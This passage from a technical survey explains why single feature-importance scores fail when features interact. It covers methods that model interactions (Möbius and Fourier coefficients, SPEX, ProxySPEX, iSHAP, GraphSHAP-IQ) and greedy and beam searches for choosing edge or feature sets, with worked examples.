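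Deletion finds both XOR features, giving each a score of 1/2. But a feature's gain on its own is zero only under some removal rules. If absent features revert to 0 and the input is (1, 1), each feature has a gain of 1 on its own and a deletion score of −1, so the two measures have opposite signs. For the parity of three features with coin-flip replacement, keeping any one or two features leaves the average output at 1/2, so testing all the pairs finds nothing either.

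These failures need different remedies, and a single score doesn't distinguish them. Oh labels each feature by comparing its effect alone, its effect in context and the effect of all the other features without it. In random forests trained on four real datasets, 45% to 57% of feature pairs with nearly equal SHAP values (Shapley values for input features) received different labels. The comparison covered only features with a clear effect and a stable label, about a quarter of the total.

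A pairwise interaction score doesn't always identify the failure type. Suppose two features are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and each counts as "on" above 0.5. In an OR with both features on, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. In an AND with the first feature on and the second off, it is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. The scores are the same even though either feature can replace the other in the OR, while in the AND the second feature blocks the first from having an effect, which Oh calls gating.

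### A score that depends on the baseline

When features interact, the score of one feature can also depend on the baseline, or reference value, chosen for another. Sarpong and Commey show this by applying integrated gradients to the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). This method multiplies a feature's change from the baseline by its average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input.

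From the baseline (0, 0), the straight path passes through the points (t, t) as t goes from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to each feature is the other feature's value, t. This averages 1/2 along the path, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2). From the baseline (1, 0), the path passes through (1, t). The first feature never changes, so its score is 0. The gradient with respect to the second is always 1, so the scores are (0, 1).

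The feature x₁ loses its credit because integrated gradients always gives zero to a feature that already has its baseline value. This would also happen in the additive function x₁ + x₂. The interaction affects x₂'s score, which doubles from 1/2 to 1 when x₁'s baseline changes, even though x₂'s own baseline stays at 0. In x₁ + x₂, x₂'s score would stay at 1.

Sarpong and Commey consider both answers valid because one explains the change in output from f(0, 0) to f(1, 1), and the other explains the change from f(1, 0) to f(1, 1). The same issue arises with circuits, where the corrupted prompt is the baseline. If an edge carries the same value on the normal and corrupted prompts, attribution patching gives it a score of zero, no matter how much another edge's effect depends on that value. A top-k list based on these scores can therefore leave out one edge of a pair that the behaviour requires.

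### How closely single scores can match a product

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, studied how closely single scores can reproduce a function that multiplies features together. They give each feature i a contribution αᵢ and remove features by setting them to zero. The insertion error for a set S is then

|v(S) − v(∅) − the sum of αᵢ over the features i in S|.

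The total insertion error is the sum of this over all 2^d subsets of the d features. It can be zero only if v is additive.

Their theorem covers features that are each 0 or 1, divided into three equal blocks. The function is the product of all the features in the first two blocks plus the product of all those in the last two. With six features, it is x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₃x₄x₅x₆. Each product is a logical AND, and the middle block belongs to both. For the input where every feature is 1, the theorem gives a lower bound on the total insertion error that holds for every choice of the αᵢ.

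The bound comes from linear programming. Choosing the αᵢ to minimise a sum of absolute errors is a linear program, and every linear program has a companion problem called its dual. Here, the value of any feasible solution of the dual is a lower bound on the smallest possible error. You et al. calculated the best such bound for d = 2 to 20 features and fitted an exponential curve to the results, approximately 4.8 + e^(1.33 + 0.20d). They conjecture, but don't prove, that the bound continues to grow exponentially.

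The number of subsets grows faster than this error, so the error per subset can still be small. If we set every αᵢ to zero, the total error is the sum of v(S) over all sets, which is 2 × 2^(d/3). With 18 features, this is 128 spread over 262,144 sets, or about 0.0005 per set. Nearly every set lacks some feature from each product, so its v(S) is zero. Scores of zero therefore match v(S) for almost every set, but they are useless as an explanation.

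Deletion produces a more worrying error. For a single product of d features, removing one or more features reduces the output from 1 to 0. The αᵢ would therefore have to sum to 1 over every nonempty set, which is impossible for two or more features. You et al. fitted a curve to this case that implies a minimum total error of about 185,000 for 20 features, or about 0.18 per set on average, for a function whose output is always 0 or 1.

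Single scores also don't reliably pick the best k features for the two overlapping products. This is a weaker requirement than matching v on all subsets, since scores can have large errors and still put the right features at the top. With 18 features, each product has 12, and the six in the middle block belong to both. The Shapley value gives 1/6 to each middle feature and 1/12 to each of the others. With k = 12, the ranking keeps the six middle features and then has to choose six from the twelve that are tied. Only two of the 924 possible choices complete a product, and the rest score zero.

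Scoring groups instead of single features removes the error. The features in each product form one group, and each of the two groups gets a score of 1 that counts only when all its features are present. The scores that count then add up to v(S) for every set S. You et al. proved more generally that m groups are enough to do this for any polynomial whose terms use m different groups of features, and that the deletion error is then also zero.

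An explanation that uses groups of features needs the right groups, and there may be very many of them. A function of d on/off features can need up to 2^d − 1 groups. The *Sum-of-Parts* system learns up to 20 groups for each input and adds up a trained model's predictions on them. Its error rate on ImageNet-S, a set of labelled photographs, was 26.7%, compared with 9.7% for the original model, so using groups isn't enough to match the original model's accuracy.

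You et al. describe these as results about "correlated features", but the theorems don't involve a data distribution. The features are "correlated" only in the sense that the target function multiplies them, which is an interaction.

### Selection by individual association

A ranking can also discard features that matter only in combination, if it is used to choose which features to consider before any combinations are examined. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, analysed this problem for classifiers built from a small number of features. Many methods first rank features by their individual association with the label, for example by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. If the label is the XOR of two fair coin flips, each coin alone provides zero bits of information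 about the label, but the two together provide one bit.

Krishnamoorthy calls features "interaction-only" when each carries almost no information about the label alone but they carry a lot together. The formal result assumes that a feature's priority is zero when its individual information is zero, and rises continuously from there. As the individual information of two interaction-only features approaches zero, their priorities do too, and a top-k filter discards both before testing them together. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is harder to determine how much accuracy is lost by filtering.

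Krishnamoorthy built a classifier that scores each pair of features by the information they provide jointly, minus what each provides separately. Replacing this criterion with individual information reduced the average AUC on 40 datasets from 0.902 to 0.853. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The drop would probably be smaller on ordinary data, because 16 of the 40 datasets were synthetic and designed to contain interactions.

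One of these tests had two interacting pairs hidden among 100 features. The pair-scoring classifier reached an AUC of 0.960, while XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.881. But a method called EBM reached 0.956, although it fits single-feature effects first and then looks for pairs that explain what is left. So a method that starts from single features can still do well if it doesn't discard the weak ones. On a test based on parity among groups of three features, all six methods stayed near chance, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52.

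The result applies to scores that assess each feature without the others, but not to deletion scores for a network that has already learned an XOR, since removing either input changes the output. It is therefore safer to build a shortlist for a later search by combining scores taken from the empty graph with scores taken from the full one. In the five-edge example, every edge has a positive score on at least one of the two. In general, though, an edge can score zero on both and still matter for sets of intermediate size.

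Individual association can also mislead when the target function is additive. Hamilton's *Correlated Variables Are Not Always Redundant* gives a linear regression in which two variables are almost uncorrelated with the outcome separately but predict it perfectly together. For example, suppose x₂ is a large random number, x₁ is the same number plus a small independent disturbance, and the outcome is x₁ − x₂. Each variable alone provides almost no information about the disturbance, but their difference equals it. The function has no interaction, so the failure comes entirely from correlation in the data. A ranking's failure to find a useful pair therefore does not prove that the model contains an interaction.

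### Credit and selection

One reply is that an importance score is meant to measure how much credit an edge deserves, not to choose which k edges to keep. Sarpong and Commey take a similar view of Shapley scores for whole datasets, calling the use of scores for selection "a separate modelling decision".

Edges c and d can each provide the same 3, so a method that divides credit can reasonably give them 1.5 each. A method that chooses a set should include just one of them, and it doesn't matter which. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) makes the same distinction formally. Methods that select features return a set, so the Shapley conditions don't apply to them directly. Some of the conditions have counterparts for sets: if two features contribute identically and a best set contains only the first, then replacing it with the second gives another best set. But there seems to be no counterpart to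 the condition that the scores sum to the total, and the conditions that do have counterparts don't determine a unique method.

Critics answer that Shapley values can be misleading. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares them with sets of features that guarantee a prediction, with no unnecessary features. A feature is "relevant" if it belongs to at least one such set. The paper discusses cases in which irrelevant features receive more Shapley credit than relevant ones.

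A model with two on/off features shows how this can happen. Its output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is 4 if x₂ = 0 and 0 if x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), x₁ guarantees the output of 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. If absent features are replaced with fair coin flips, the average output is 1.5 with neither feature, 1 with x₁ alone, 0.5 with x₂ alone and 1 with both. Adding x₁ first lowers the average by 0.5 and adding it second raises it by 0.5, which average to a Shapley value of zero. The irrelevant feature x₂ has a Shapley value of −0.5.

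*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the reply that attribution and selection measure different things. It rejects this reply, arguing that people would still be misled whatever meaning the scores were given. It also cites an earlier justification of Shapley values, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero. Shapley values can still be defended on this point, because in the two-feature model x₂ affects the output when x₁ = 0 and so has influence in the sense that the Shapley value uses. The score is calculated correctly, but it is a mistake to read it as a measure of what the prediction needs.

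Others doubt that a single number per feature can express credit well when features interact. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why importance should be additive at all in that case. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives an example in which each of d features receives f(x)/d, whatever its value. This also happens when a model multiplies independent features that each average zero. If there are two features with values 4 and 0.5, the output is 2 and each gets a score of 1, because neither affects the average output without the other. An equal split is defensible, but it doesn't show how the output depends on either feature.

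The reply about credit holds when someone wants to divide up a total, has chosen the baseline and removal rule to suit the question, and reports all the scores without treating the highest few as an explanation. It also holds when v is close enough to additive that the scores rank sets correctly anyway. It fails for methods that sort their scores and keep the top k, as most of the methods for input edges and circuits do, because they use credit scores to choose a set.

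## Modelling the interactions, then choosing the set

Instead of dividing an interaction among the edges that take part in it, an explanation can report it as a separate term. In the five-edge example, let each letter equal 1 if its edge is kept and 0 if it isn't. The value function is then

v = 4ab + 3c + 3d − 3cd + 2g.

The term 4ab adds 4 only if a and b are both kept, and −3cd cancels the second 3 if c and d are both kept. These five terms reproduce all 32 values of v.

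The formula gives the best set of each size. With one edge, c or d gives 3, g gives 2, and a or b gives 0. With two edges, a and b give 4, but c and g give 5. With three, a, b and c give 7, because adding c to a and b gains 3, while adding g gains only 2. With four, a, b, c and g give 9, and adding d to these gains 3 − 3 = 0. The best set includes g at k = 2, omits it at k = 3 and includes it again at k = 4, so no single ranking gives the best set at every size.

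Every value function can be written as a sum of such products, in exactly one way. The coefficient of a set S, known as its Möbius coefficient, is

m(S) = the sum, over all subsets T of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T).

For two edges, this is the pairwise interaction I(i, j), and for three, it is the part of their joint value that no smaller combination accounts for. But n edges have 2ⁿ coefficients, so the formula helps only if most are zero or small enough to ignore.

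Choosing the best set can be hard even when the formula is short. If each term adds 1 for including a particular pair of features, the best set of k features is the one that contains the most of these pairs. Finding it is the densest-k-subgraph problem, which is NP-hard.

### Interaction indices

An interaction index scores all combinations of up to ℓ features and includes the effects of larger combinations in these scores. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for several indices. The Shapley–Taylor index keeps m(S) for sets with fewer than ℓ features and divides the m(S) of each larger set equally among its subsets of size ℓ. Faith-Shap uses the scores whose sums best fit v over all sets, weighting the sets as KernelSHAP does when it fits a linear model.

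Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap differ on the function xyz, which is 1 if x, y and z are all kept and 0 otherwise. With ℓ = 2, Shapley–Taylor gives 1/3 to each pair and 0 to each single feature, while Faith-Shap gives 1/2 to each pair and −1/6 to each single feature. Both sets of scores sum to 1. If only x and y are kept, the true value is 0, but the scores for x, y and their pair add up to 1/3 under Shapley–Taylor and 1/6 under Faith-Shap. In the five-edge example, no term has more than two edges, so with ℓ = 2 both indices return the coefficients of the formula.

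The difficulty is the number of combinations, which grows roughly as n^ℓ for combinations of up to ℓ of n features. A hundred features have about 79 million combinations of up to five, and the 32,000 component edges of GPT-2 Small have 512 million pairs. Kang and colleagues could fit all pairs for inputs of up to 63 features, all triples for up to 31, and all groups of four for only up to 15. *H-Sets* (2026), which uses second derivatives to find interacting sets of pixels in image classifiers, describes Faith-Shap as impractical for images.

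A less ambitious approach scores only pairs of features, using inputs close to the original. Oh's method, localized CBFI (case-based feature importance), replaces two features with values from other data points, separately and together, and compares the effects. To avoid testing every pair in large datasets, it first ranks features by their interaction with all the others, then tests pairs among the top 12.

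Localized CBFI found interacting pairs less accurately than an existing Shapley-based index, k-SII. Oh tested both on models fitted to noisy data from functions with known interactions. Of the pairs that CBFI ranked highest, 86% to 91% were real, compared with 94% to 95% for k-SII, which was also slightly faster. CBFI also labels the pairs, which an interaction score alone does not do, and its labels distinguished redundant features from gated ones about 75% of the time. But Oh got equally good labels by applying the same rules to k-SII scores, so the benefit comes from the rules and not from the new way of measuring interactions.

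*Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026), a second paper on the method, makes stronger claims but seems to have a sign error. Its formula subtracts the effects of removing each feature separately from the effect of removing both, and a positive result counts as synergy. For edges a and b, removing either one or both lowers the score by 4, so the result is 4 − 4 − 4 = −4. The formula would therefore classify this synergistic pair as suppressive and the redundant pair, c and d, as synergistic.

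### Grouping the features

A complete list of interactions can be too long to use. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from ten features. NSHAP, which scores every subset of features, returned 751 non-zero values for a single prediction. SHAP returned only ten, but they were confusing because winter appeared to increase demand. The paper's own method, iSHAP, grouped season, temperature and humidity. This explained the prediction, because the day was dry and fairly warm for winter.

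iSHAP divides the features into groups that don't overlap. With v shifted so that v(∅) = 0, it looks for the division that minimises

(v(N) − the sum of v(S) over the groups S)² + λ × the number of pairs that share a group.

The first part measures how far the groups are from adding up to the prediction. The second part penalises large groups, because otherwise one group containing every feature would always fit perfectly. Each group's final score is its Shapley value, computed by adding or removing whole groups instead of single features.

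Ten features can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, and the number grows faster than exponentially, so iSHAP first runs a statistical test on every pair. The test measures the pair's interaction while random selections of the other features are present, and iSHAP links the two features if the average interaction differs significantly from zero. Only features connected by a chain of links may share a group. An exact version of iSHAP then tries every remaining division, while a greedy version starts with each feature in its own group and repeatedly makes the merger that most improves the objective.

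To test the scores, Xu and colleagues mixed the features of two data points and used the explanations of both to predict the model's output for the mixture. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the output that the predictions explain. On a credit dataset, iSHAP reached an R² of 0.9, while SHAP, NSHAP and LIME reached between 0.6 and 0.7. The exact version handled up to 32 features within an hour, and the greedy version handled hundreds.

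However, opposite interactions can cancel, because the objective compares only the sum of the groups with the full prediction. In the five-edge example, the groups {a, b}, {c, d} and {g} add up to 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, which is exactly right, with a penalty of 2λ. Five separate edges add up to 8, a squared error of only 1, because ignoring the synergy lowers the total by 4 and ignoring the redundancy raises it by 3. If λ is above 0.5, the separate edges score better. The greedy version would do worse, because merging a and b first raises the total to 12, and merging c and d first lowers it to 5. Both are further from 9 than 8 is, so a search that stops when no merger helps would find no interactions for any λ.

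The pairwise test can also miss an interaction that changes sign. An example is the parity of three features that all equal 1, with absent features set to 0. Any two of them have an interaction of −2 when the third is absent and +2 when it is present. If the third is present half the time, the interaction averages to zero, so iSHAP doesn't link the two.

Groups are also less useful than the formula for choosing a set of limited size. Edges c and d belong in one group because they interact, but a good explanation needs only one of them. Non-overlapping groups can't represent a feature that takes part in two separate interactions, although the overlapping groups in Sum-of-Parts can.

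### Exact interactions in a GNN

In some GNNs, most interactions are exactly zero because messages travel only a short distance. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) used this in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* to calculate all the others. They treat the nodes of the input graph as the features, and remove a node by replacing its feature vector with the average over the graph.

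After two layers, a node's state depends only on nodes within two steps of it. If the model adds or averages the final node states and then applies a linear output layer, its output is a sum of functions, one for each node, that each depend only on that node's two-step neighbourhood. If no neighbourhood contains all the nodes in a set, none of these functions depends on all of them, so the set's Möbius coefficient is zero.

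For example, a chain of 30 atoms has about a billion subsets. In a one-layer GNN, each neighbourhood consists of an atom and the atoms next to it. Only 116 subsets, including the empty set, fit inside one of these neighbourhoods, so 116 runs of the model are enough to find every coefficient. For a real molecule with 30 atoms, the method, GraphSHAP-IQ, needed 7,693 runs. It saves fewer runs when the graph is denser or the GNN is deeper, because the neighbourhoods are larger. With three layers, it still needed at least 100 times fewer runs than testing every subset would on all eight chemical datasets.

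Some of the interactions in the results involve many more than two atoms. In one molecule containing a benzene ring, the largest positive coefficient was for the interaction among all six ring atoms. In a molecule that the GNN classified as mutagenic, the interactions within the NO2 groups contributed more than the individual nitrogen atoms did.

The method depends on the GNN's final steps being linear. When Muschalik and colleagues gave a GNN a two-layer network as its output stage, interactions appeared between atoms that shared no neighbourhood. For the same reason, the method explains the logit instead of the probability. They removed nodes, but they point out that the method would work with other kinds of removal, as long as changes outside a node's neighbourhood still can't affect its state.

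### SPEX

The attention in a transformer connects distant words, so we can't rule out interactions by distance. SPEX (short for Spectral Explainer), the method of Kang and colleagues, assumes instead that only a few interactions are large, without assuming which ones. It writes v as a sum of parity terms instead of products. The coefficient of a set T, called its Fourier coefficient, is

F(T) = the average, over all 2ⁿ sets S, of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × v(S).

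The sign is positive if S contains an even number of T's members and negative if it contains an odd number. Adding F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T| over all T gives back v(S). In the five-edge example, eight of the 32 coefficients are non-zero:

| Set T | F(T) |
|---|---|
| ∅ | 4.25 |
| {a}, {b}, {g} | −1 each |
| {a, b} | 1 |
| {c}, {d}, {c, d} | −0.75 each |

Fourier coefficients are harder to interpret than 4ab + 3c + 3d − 3cd + 2g, but easier to estimate from noisy measurements. The Möbius coefficient of ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 values of v, so small errors can accumulate. Errors tend to cancel in a Fourier coefficient because it is an average. SPEX can then convert the Fourier coefficients into products, Shapley values or interaction indices.

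SPEX finds the large coefficients without testing every T. It chooses its masks (the sets S on which it runs the model) so that the coefficients fall into 256 bins, and it measures only the sum of each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient. To identify that coefficient's T, SPEX repeats the measurements after switching a chosen group of features in every mask, so that kept features are removed and removed features are kept. The coefficient changes sign if the group contains an odd number of T's members.

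SPEX therefore learns the answer to one yes-or-no question about T from each group. It takes the groups from an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages from noisy signals. About 5 log₂ n groups are enough to identify a T of up to five features, and if T is smaller, the code can also correct a few wrong answers. SPEX then subtracts the coefficients it has found, which may leave other coefficients alone in their bins, and repeats the process.

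Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, a small language model, DistilBERT, classified the sentiment of film reviews, with each word as a feature. In the other two, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model used Wikipedia sentences to answer questions (HotpotQA) and answered counting or arithmetic questions about a paragraph (DROP). For these two tasks, v was the log-probability of the model's original answer, adjusted for length. SPEX used 27,648 masks for inputs of 37 to 92 features and 39,168 for inputs of 467 to 973. The table gives the average R² on new random masks.

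| Task and number of features | SPEX | Best linear fit | Fit with all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | too slow |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | too slow |

SPEX did better than the linear fits on every task, though only slightly on long DROP paragraphs. Fitting all pairs did about as well where it was possible, so SPEX's main advantage is that it works on long inputs.

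For reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX used about 100 coefficients on average, fewer than the number of words. This supports the assumption that few interactions are large, but about a quarter of the variation remained unexplained, which could come from many small terms that SPEX isn't designed to find. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced language models' outputs on every possible mask, which is feasible to check only with few features. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) used SPEX on scores for protein designs and also found that relatively few coefficients, mostly for small sets, explained most of the variation.

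HotpotQA also includes human annotations of the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's top interactions matched these sentences better than third-order Faith-Shap's. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three annotated sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations are a flat list. Such a list can show that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that it correctly described how the model combines them.

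### ProxySPEX

Running a large model tens of thousands of times for one explanation takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold by assuming that when an interaction has a large coefficient, some of its subsets usually do too. Boosted decision trees can use this pattern. A tree splits the masks on one feature at a time, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

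ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks that keep each feature with probability 1/2, then trains the trees to predict v from the mask. The trees serve as a surrogate for the model, and their Fourier coefficients can be calculated exactly without running the model again. The calculation works upwards from the leaves. At a split on feature i, if the coefficient for a set of features T is x in the "removed" branch and y in the "kept" branch, the new coefficient is (x + y)/2 for T and (x − y)/2 for T with i added.

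A tree for the term 4ab can split on a, and then on b if a is kept. The split on b has leaves 0 and 4, which give F(∅) = 2 and F({b}) = −2. The branch without a is always 0. Combining the two branches gives 1 for ∅, −1 for {a}, −1 for {b} and 1 for {a, b}, which are the coefficients of 4ab. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients of all the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on reviews and captioned images.

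### From coefficients to a set

The surrogate makes it possible to choose a set without running the model again. ProxySPEX first converts the Fourier coefficients back into products, then gives each feature and each product a variable y that must be 0 or 1. To find the best k edges in the five-edge example, a solver would

maximise 4y_ab + 3y_c + 3y_d − 3y_cd + 2y_g,

subject to

- y_ab ≤ y_a and y_ab ≤ y_b;
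- y_cd ≤ y_c and y_cd ≤ y_d;
- y_a + y_b ≤ 1 + y_ab and y_c + y_d ≤ 1 + y_cd;
- y_a + y_b + y_c + y_d + y_g ≤ k.

The first constraints prevent the solver from counting the 4 unless it keeps both a and b. The third line prevents it from leaving out the −3 when it keeps both c and d. All the expressions are linear, so this is an integer linear program, for which good general solvers exist. These programs can take exponential time in the worst case, but Butler and colleagues found that with a few hundred terms, solving them took negligible time compared with running the language model and fitting the trees.

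Butler and colleagues mostly used the program for removal. For a given r, it picks the r features whose removal changes the surrogate's output most. These needn't be the best features to keep, since removing a alone eliminates the 4, but eliminating the 3 requires removing both c and d. With r = 3, the program would remove c, d and either a or b, which lowers the score from 9 to 2.

The main comparison was with LASSO, which fits a linear model and shrinks small coefficients to zero. A linear surrogate is additive, so sorting its coefficients solves the same problem exactly, without an integer program. With enough random masks and little shrinkage, LASSO would give a, b and g coefficients of 2 and c and d coefficients of 1.5, matching their Shapley values. With r = 3, it would remove a, b and g, leaving a score of 3. This linear model explains 73% of the variation in v across random masks,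 so a model that fits fairly well can still choose the wrong set.

### What the surrogate gained

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews, HotpotQA, DROP, and images with captions. Each input had between 60 and 512 features (words, sentences or image patches). The models were DistilBERT for the reviews, CLIP for the images, and a Llama 3 model for the two question-answering tasks (8 billion parameters according to the main text, 3 billion according to the appendix). ProxySPEX ran the model on α × n log₂ n masked inputs, where n is the number of features and α was between 2 and 8. For 100 features, this is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs, compared with about 20,000 or more for SPEX.

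ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than LASSO's on average, and it kept improving with more masks after LASSO's had stopped. Removing the features chosen by the integer program also changed the real model's output over 20% more than removing LASSO's. With the same number of masks, SPEX beat LASSO on this removal test only for the film reviews. To reach the same R², ProxySPEX took about a third of SPEX's total time with DistilBERT and a fifth with CLIP.

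The removal result is more relevant than R² to choosing a set. With 400 words, nearly every random mask keeps between 170 and 230 of them, so R² measures the surrogate's accuracy only when about half the words are kept. The surrogate has to extrapolate to predict the effect of removing ten words or keeping only ten. The removal test checks the first case against the real model but not the second, which matters when a small explanation has to work on its own.

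Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to choose which attention heads to keep in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They worked with three groups of three layers, at the beginning, middle and end of the network, with 96 heads in each group. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history, with the outputs of the removed heads set to zero and those of the remaining heads scaled up to compensate. For each group, they measured the value function on 5,000 random sets of heads, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

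They then used the integer program to choose the best heads for several size limits, and tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions. The heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen with LASSO, and than the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. The accuracy results are direct evidence that modelling interactions can improve the choice of components. But they come from one model and one subject, and a single test question changes accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

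The method would be hard to apply to component edges. Under the same formula for the number of masks, the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 Small would require one to four million runs. A researcher would first have to shortlist the edges or combine them into larger units such as heads.

### When smaller sets leave no trace

ProxySPEX depends on the assumption that large interactions leave traces in smaller sets. An AND term such as 4ab does, because it has coefficients of size 1 for a alone, for b alone and for the pair. A tree that splits on a therefore reduces its error immediately and can then split on b. But if v is a parity term, which depends only on whether an odd number of five features is kept, the only non-zero coefficient apart from F(∅) belongs to all five together. Splitting on fewer than five of them doesn't reduce the error, so a tree that chooses splits by error reduction has no basis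 for choosing these features.

Butler and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial function made of ten parity terms, each with five features. Boosted trees modelled it poorly, although they did much better than the other surrogates on a function in which every subset of each interaction also had a coefficient. SPEX doesn't need the subsets to have coefficients, because it identifies each set directly from its pattern of signs. It therefore makes a weaker assumption but needs more runs.

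To find out which case is more typical of language models, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on film reviews and captioned images until its R² exceeded 0.9. They took the feature sets with the k largest coefficients and, for each set, calculated what fraction of its subsets with one feature fewer also had coefficients among the k largest. This fraction averaged above 80% for every k they tried.

That figure probably overstates the case. A single feature has only one smaller set, the empty set, so it passes whenever F(∅) is among the largest coefficients. If 80% of the coefficients belong to single features, the average is then at least 80% even if every larger interaction fails. A stricter measure counts a coefficient only if all its subsets are also on the list. It was lower and fell somewhat as k grew, but Butler and colleagues judged that it still strongly supported the assumption. They also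 found that nearly every set on the list could be built up one feature at a time without leaving the list. So parity seems to be rare among the large interactions in these two tasks, though it may not be in arithmetic or logic problems.

Large AND terms are hard to detect with random masks. If ten edges are worth 4 only when all ten are kept, the term has 1,024 Fourier coefficients, each of size 0.004, because a random mask keeps all ten edges only once in 1,024 tries. A surrogate could miss this term entirely and still have an R² close to 1. Deletion scores would detect it easily, so masks that keep nearly every edge are a useful addition to random ones.

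*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also fits trees to masked outputs but calculates interaction indices directly from the leaves. This avoids the Fourier step, whose computation can grow as 4 to the power of the tree's depth, so the trees can be deeper. ProxySHAP then uses the same masks to estimate the interactions in the difference between v and the trees' predictions, and adds these estimates to the indices calculated from the trees. In principle, this can recover interactions that the trees missed.

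ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and another leading method across 54 datasets. But its correction becomes noisy as the number of features and the size of the interactions grow. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, and for larger problems only with very many masks. Long prompts and circuits usually have many more features than that, so their explanations still depend largely on how well the trees fit the model.

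## Searching directly for a set of edges or features

A direct search runs the model on candidate sets and compares their scores, instead of choosing a set from a fitted surrogate. Most such searches rely on an edge's conditional gain, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where S is the set chosen so far. They measure this gain again whenever S changes, whereas a static ranking measures it only once.

*Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a chemical example of why this might matter. A GNN had classified a molecule as mutagenic, and a gradient method ranked a nitrogen–carbon bond highest. When the GNN received only that bond, it gave the mutagenic class a probability of 0.31, and adding a carbon–carbon double bond raised the probability only to 0.35. When it received a single nitrogen–oxygen bond instead, the probability was 0.72, and with two such bonds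 it was 0.95.

These numbers show that the gradient ranking was poor, but not that the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds are synergistic. If each bond scores 0.72 alone, their interaction is 0.95 − 0.72 − 0.72 + v(∅), which is positive only if the empty graph scores above 0.49. Whether the bonds are synergistic doesn't matter for a search, because it measures the second bond's gain with the first already in place.

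### Greedy search on the five-edge graph

Forward greedy search starts with no edges and repeatedly adds the one with the largest conditional gain. Backward greedy search starts with every edge and repeatedly removes the one whose loss lowers v least. In the five-edge example, they reach these scores:

| Size limit k | Forward greedy | Backward greedy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
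| 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The forward search adds c and then g. At k = 3, adding a, b or d gains nothing, so the three tie. The table breaks ties alphabetically, so the search adds a, and then adding b brings the score to 9. If the search had added d instead, its score would still be 5 at k = 4.

The backward search first removes c or d, which doesn't lower the score. Removing the other copy would now lower it by 3, so the search removes g next and reaches the best triple. At k = 2 it has a and b left, for a score of 4, and can't add g back. At k = 1 it keeps either a or b, and each scores 0 alone, so the choice doesn't matter.

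Updating the gains helps both searches handle redundancy. The forward search doesn't add the redundant d second, and the backward search doesn't remove both copies, as a rule based on single deletions would. But the forward search still misses the synergy between a and b until it happens to add one of them. In this example, running both searches and keeping the better set at each size always gives the best score, but this isn't guaranteed in other graphs.

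Greedy search takes little computation on small graphs. To choose six of 30 bonds, the forward search needs 30 + 29 + 28 + 27 + 26 + 25 = 165 runs of the model, and the backward search needs 444. Trying every set of six would take 593,775 runs.

### Beams and exchanges

Beam search keeps the best b sets at each size instead of only one, and tries adding every remaining edge to each of them. The best set at one size can grow from a set that was not the best at the previous size, so the best sets need not be nested.

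A beam of width two still misses the best triple in the example. The search keeps c and d at the first step, then {c, g} and {d, g}, and every triple containing either pair scores 5. With a width of three, the result depends on how the search breaks a five-way tie for third place at k = 2. A width of four is always enough. The search then keeps a or b at the first step, even though both score 0, so it can try {a, b} at the second step, which scores 4 and ranks third.

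Fraiman and Li (2022), in *Beam Search for Feature Selection*, tested this on simulated data by choosing two of ten features for training a classifier. The first two features were useless separately, but their correlation was 0.9 in one class and −0.9 in the other. Two more features were each slightly informative, and the remaining six were noise. With quadratic discriminant analysis, a classifier that can use correlations, the average error rate was 35.4% for forward search and 18.4% for a beam of width five. With a linear classifier, which can't use the difference in correlation, the two searches had practically the same error rate.

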